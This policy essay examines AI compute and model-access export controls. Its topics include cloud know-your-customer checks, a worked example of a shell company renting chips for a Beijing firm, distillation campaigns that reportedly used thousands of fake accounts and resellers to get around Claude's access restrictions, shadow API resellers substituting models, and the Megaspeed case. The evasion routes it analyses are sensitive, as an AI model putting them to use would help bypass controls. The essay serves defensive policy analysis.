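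American banks report suspicions to FinCEN and may share some of them with each other under legal protection. Cloud companies have no comparable system for AI customers, and a customer refused by one can go to another or divide its work among several, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

Splitting a training run between providers is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because training a large model requires fast connections between the chips. But a customer could train for a month with one provider, then take the unfinished model to the next. If a run needs 20% more operations than Egan and Heim's threshold and the customer splits it equally between three providers, each sees only 40% of the threshold, too little to trigger the 50% warning. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, since the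 speed shows that the customer is working on the scale of a much larger run. BIS already bases its threshold on speed, but doesn't add up rentals in unlinked data centres.

Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing information. Egan and Heim ask the antitrust authorities for guidance and note that the authorities earlier said a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Cloud companies could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common.

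This doesn't protect a customer whom one provider has wrongly put on its list. In one experiment, software recognised different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large customers were hiding a training run, and the software flagged 95% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag about 10 customers correctly and about 50 wrongly. If providers shared all the flags, those 50 might be unable to rent from any provider.

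Providers could limit the damage by sharing a name only after an employee has investigated, only for large clusters, and only for a fixed period. A government office could hold the list, so that competitors don't see each other's customers. Customers would still struggle to challenge a report. Banks aren't allowed to tell customers they have been reported, because a warning would help criminals, but an innocent company can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. The provider could keep the report secret but explain why it refused service, and the government office could review old reports without waiting for a complaint.

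### A shell company rents 2,000 chips

A three-month-old Singapore company with one director and no products asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a Japanese reseller for four months. The real user will be an AI company in Beijing. The reseller rents the chips from a Japanese data centre. At $2 per chip-hour, the shell company will pay $96,000 a day, or about $11.5 million in all.

The rental amounts to about 32 million TPP, well above BIS's threshold of 12 million. It therefore needs a licence even though it goes through a reseller, but only if one of the firms involved learns of the link to Beijing.

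| Control | When it applies | Would it catch the shell company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's questions about the data centre's customers | Before the chips arrive | No, the shell company may not exist yet |
| Data centre's ownership check on the reseller | When the reseller signs | No, the reseller really is Japanese |
| Data centre's check on the reseller's customers | Before they get access | Probably, if it asks for their finances |
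| IP address check | At sign-up and login | No, the connection comes from Singapore |
| Screening against official lists | At sign-up | No, the company is new and on no list |
| Ownership documents | At sign-up | Perhaps, but someone may hold the shares for the real owner |
| Source of funds and line of business | At sign-up | Probably |
| Check on who pays | At the first payment | Yes, if the money comes directly from Beijing |
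| Suspicious-activity report | Usually within 30 days of noticing the problem | Perhaps, but late |
| Annual audit | Up to a year later | Only after the run has ended |

The reseller is most likely to expose the shell company by asking how a three-month-old company with no products can afford $11.5 million. It should ask this before giving the company access, and refuse if it gets no good answer. But the reseller earns money from the deal, so it may prefer not to ask.

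The broker's duty would help here by making the data centre responsible for the reseller's customers too. Legal 500 advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, as well as who signed the contract. If the data centre had to approve every customer that wanted more than, say, 100 chips, a problem customer would get through only if both the reseller and the data centre missed it.

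Speed matters more in controlling compute than it usually does in finance. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 2,000 H100s could repeat that model's final training run in about 58 days. If a bank noticed an odd payment on the first day and reported it 30 days later, the customer could already be halfway through such a run. An annual audit would only help to punish those responsible. The most important controls are therefore those that apply before the customer gets access.

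The Beijing company could also hide behind a real business. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a company whose normal work explains its need for chips. A Singapore software firm with 80 employees and five years of accounts would pass most of the checks in the table.

An employee might still report it. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposes copying the SEC's reward programme. According to Scher, the SEC programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. On a $120 million penalty, that would be $12 million to $36 million. But the reward depends on what the government collects, and it might collect nothing from a Singapore front company with no American assets. The programme would work better against a data centre or chip supplier that knew about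 the arrangement and still wanted to buy or sell American chips.

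## How well do the restrictions hold, and what do they cost?

Anthropic does not serve customers in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 false accounts and used the answers to improve their own models.

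### Copying Claude

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so many of them probably looked ordinary on their own.

Anthropic identified the companies by connecting accounts to each other and then to people. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. IP addresses also helped, mainly by linking accounts, although IP restrictions had not kept those accounts out.

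Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Closing accounts didn't end such campaigns, because the companies bought access from resellers who replaced the closed accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

Sixteen million answers is a lot of training material. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which its own R1 model had written. Compared with that training set, MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many answers and DeepSeek less than a fifth as many. The counts don't show how much any of the three companies' models improved.

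OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. The two accounts support each other, but both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. Neither account includes records that an outsider could check.

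### What the resellers sell

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched for and directly tested "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without regional limits and don't disclose how they obtain it. They first checked papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model over the internet used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

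Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing the style of their answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity test, though such tests can be wrong. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. A gap that large on the same questions is hard to explain by chance, but it could come from a fault in the service as well as from a substituted model. These three services may also not be typical of the other 14.

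A later study of newer models found better results. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that did not. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official API counted for the same request, and at least one of them charged for the excess.

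The other 11 resellers passed the comparison of answers, so a buyer can probably get the real model, or something close to it, from many of them. But Wu and colleagues chose services that had English websites and took cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. They didn't measure how many people in barred countries use resellers, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

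### Megaspeed

The largest known case involving computing power is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. It serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg examined Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since 2023.

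Megaspeed may have rented these chips to Chinese companies, smuggled some of them into China, or both. There is much more evidence of renting. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters review of internal records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. This total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it does not measure sales. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two of its refundable deposits were $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion.

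In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 computing modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million. A $1.1 billion supplement among the Apex deals adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), which is exactly 180 petaflops for each of 249 modules. A 72-chip rack of this generation can do about that much with 16-bit numbers, so Megaspeed probably ordered the modules to serve Alibaba's unit. If so, this one supplement comes to about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

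Reuters could not determine which of the deals went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone had the necessary licences. The records don't prove that Chinese firms used the chips remotely, as Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* points out. Since most lawyers thought such rentals were legal at the time, the records may mainly show how large a gap the old rules left.

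The evidence of smuggling covers far fewer chips. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) describes loan documents that Bloomberg found in China. In January 2025, a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng pledged 193 servers as security. At least 74 of them, in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed, contained Nvidia chips that require a licence for export to China. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, founded Longteng, but she sold her shares in 2017 and nobody has shown that she was involved in buying the servers.

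At the usual eight chips per server, 74 servers hold about 600 chips, less than 0.5% of Megaspeed's imports. Some of the servers had been sold to Aperia, another Singapore company, which denies wrongdoing. The documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but weak evidence that Megaspeed sent them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, American officials had also noticed that Megaspeed imported more chips than its declared data centres could account for. The missing chips could be in China, but could also be in storage or in buildings Megaspeed hadn't declared.

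The authorities took a long time to act. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline. A month later, Megaspeed placed the $804 million order with Aivres, a Californian server supplier, so Nvidia's decision did not stop it from looking for Nvidia chips elsewhere.

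Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay. The listing also covers Alibaba's unit. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips and that Megaspeed has said it obeys all relevant laws. Prosecutors have not announced charges against Megaspeed, but they have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

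Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such listings to goods made abroad, and most of these chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS presumes it will deny export licenses for a listed company. This looks right for advanced chips, but the restrictions may still not cover weaker chips made abroad.

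These figures have very different origins:

| Figure | Who produced it | What outsiders have confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges | Anthropic, from its own records | Nothing in public, though unnamed companies supported some of the attributions |
| 11 of 24 reseller offerings failed an identity test | Zhang and colleagues | The testers are independent of the model companies and describe their method |
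| 136,000 chips imported | Bloomberg, from customs records | The records are official, but don't show where the chips went next |
| $13.3 billion in deals | Megaspeed, in internal records | Reuters read the records but could not confirm that the deals went through |

### Stopping, slowing and tracing

A restriction can stop someone from using a model or a chip, make the use slower or more expensive, or leave evidence that helps the authorities later. How well it does each of these depends on the user.

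Casual users are the easiest to stop. Country blocks on chatbots presumably stop people who won't go to much trouble, much as the block on Iranian addresses stopped some of Exodus's users. Those who persist may not pay more, since many resellers charge less than the official price, but resellers are less reliable. Customers may get a different model from the one they paid for, and four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found have already closed. Restrictions leave little useful evidence about these users, and prosecutors would have little reason to pursue them.

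The restrictions seem to stop companies from using the models openly, but not to stop those determined to get access. The revenue Anthropic expected to lose from its ban on Chinese-controlled firms suggests that the ban ended a good deal of ordinary business, though some of those customers may have returned through resellers. The ban did not keep out the three laboratories.

There is better evidence that restrictions raise companies' costs, at least for chips. A Financial Times investigation in 2025 found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* puts the price of a rack the size of a large suitcase at about $489,000, around 50% more than in the United States. A 50% premium would hurt a start-up but probably not a company of Alibaba's size. Companies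 that rented chips abroad may have avoided it.

Companies also leave the most evidence, because they need invoices, loans, customs forms and many accounts, all of which investigators have used. But a company may have finished its model by the time the authorities can prove anything.

The evidence that restrictions work against states is poor on all three counts. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses the case). An intelligence agency needs only a few accounts for such work, and if it loses those accounts, it can run downloaded models on its own computers. Tracing the operation let Anthropic describe it publicly, but the people responsible are unlikely to face trial.

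### Allies and the American switch

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had its clearest effect on America's allies. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could suddenly "turn off the switch", it would harm its own AI companies and the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the case showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta employee, told colleagues that Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

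Marta Granados Hernández, who collected these last two reactions for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access pushes allies as well as rivals to look for alternatives. The Commission had announced a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology before the order was issued, but the order gave the plan's supporters an obvious example. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

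It will be hard for such projects to become independent. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that many national models start from American or Chinese ones. The Emirati reasoning model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen. An ally that wants to escape Washington's influence may therefore rely on a Chinese company's work, though Beijing can't switch off weights the ally has already downloaded.

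### Foreign researchers and refused users

The June order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees for two weeks. American officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all US laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites a report in The Information for this account, argues for vetting people individually against published criteria. It accepts that the risk is real, because someone testing an unreleased model for its knowledge of chemical weapons may see controlled information in the answers.

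Vetting individuals is slower than applying a nationality rule but much better at identifying people who pose a danger. A ban on foreigners would exclude a Canadian safety researcher with a clean record and admit an American whom a foreign agency had recruited. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order listed personnel vetting among the help that government agencies may offer AI companies.

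The June shutdown, which also cut off Americans, is the largest known case of permitted users losing access. There seem to be no public figures for everyday mistakes, such as a location check turning away a traveller, so it is impossible to say whether country blocks wrongly refuse thousands of people a year or millions.

Efforts to stop evasion cause part of the burden on honest users. After the February findings, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because these were the routes false accounts had used most. If 1% of the accounts in these groups were false and each check required an identity document, the company or its contractor would handle documents from about 99 honest people for every false account.

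Barred users who go through a reseller can lose even more privacy, because the reseller can read everything that passes through it. Of the 17 services in Zhang and colleagues' study, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, so customers may be sending unpublished research or company code to strangers.

The unreliable resellers also affect people who never use them. Researchers who buy access from one may report results for GPT-5 that came from a different model, and their readers can't tell. On safety tests, some resellers' models scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official model, and others scored lower. An American laboratory that relied on such results could misjudge its own model.

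### Are customers turning to Chinese models?

Chinese open-weight models have become very popular. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, according to National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times, and about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face were based on them.

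These figures don't show that access restrictions caused the shift. OpenRouter's customers can easily change models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Companies that deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its figures. Chinese models are also cheap, and customers can download and adapt them, so they would attract many users even if every American model were available everywhere. The June order didn't last long and left Anthropic's older models available. Comparing customers' choices before and after 12 June, separately for American and foreign customers, would provide much better evidence.

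The fear of losing access may matter more in the long run. A company that spends two years building its products around a model wants to know that it will still have the model. RUSI, a British security think tank, expects restrictions to make countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia more reluctant to depend on closed American models. It notes that Huawei is already marketing DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. The prediction is reasonable, but so far it rests on incentives and a few examples.

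Chip controls may have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware argues that they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, though these still lag behind Nvidia's. American policy has also been inconsistent. Licensing records show that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, more than six times as many as Megaspeed had imported in Bloomberg's count. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 to China. If those sales had gone ahead, strict controls on rentals would have been much harder to justify.

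### How much time do the restrictions buy?

The strongest argument for the restrictions is that they keep rivals behind for a while. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tried to measure the gap. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from about six months earlier. (Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the gap between their releases was closer to four months.)

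A lead of six to eight months can be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, defenders who get it first have that long to repair their systems. But the measurements can't show how much of the gap is due to restrictions. American companies also have more money and computing power of their own, and might be ahead without any country rules. Two results for different companies' models also aren't enough to establish that the gap is shrinking.

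The gap also limits how long a block is useful. Once anyone could download GLM-5.2, refusing a Chinese user access to Opus 4.6 no longer withheld much general ability. It may still have withheld skill at the most difficult hacking work, where RUSI finds that the best closed models keep an advantage. Restrictions therefore make most sense for a provider's newest models and for skills that open models don't yet have.

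Anthropic says the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories doesn't prove that export controls have failed, because it depends in significant part on abilities copied from American models. If so, better enforcement could widen the gap between American and Chinese models. But copying may not explain all of the progress. A model trained on another model's answers will usually stay behind it, but in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. One leaderboard is weak evidence, but it suggests that Moonshot, one of the companies accused of copying, can do more than imitate.

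Supporters also hope that restrictions leave fewer capable attackers. This is plausible for criminals with little money or skill, who may buy access from a reseller and receive a weaker model, but much less plausible for state groups. An attacker who reaches the real model still faces the provider's filters for dangerous requests, which apply regardless of the user's country. These filters may prevent more attacks than the country restrictions, but nobody has published figures that separate the two effects.

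Restrictions can also give Washington leverage. At the G7 summit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access to frontier models for "trusted partners", and a government might agree to stricter chip controls in return for that access. Allies can't easily refuse because there are so few alternatives at the frontier. But each time Washington uses this leverage without warning, it weakens it, because allies then have more reason to accept a model that is half a year older but that nobody can take away.

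The objection that restrictions fall on the wrong people has good support. A well-funded laboratory can spread its work over thousands of accounts, while a graduate student in Beijing gets whatever a reseller chooses to send. The number of people a country block keeps out is therefore a poor measure of its security value. The restrictions still have some use, because even a well-funded laboratory has to spend time and money getting around them and risks exposure.

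RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access to the most capable models, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how someone can challenge a refusal. Better answers to these questions would help the Canadian researcher and the wrongly refused traveller, but not the student in Beijing, whom the rule excludes on purpose.
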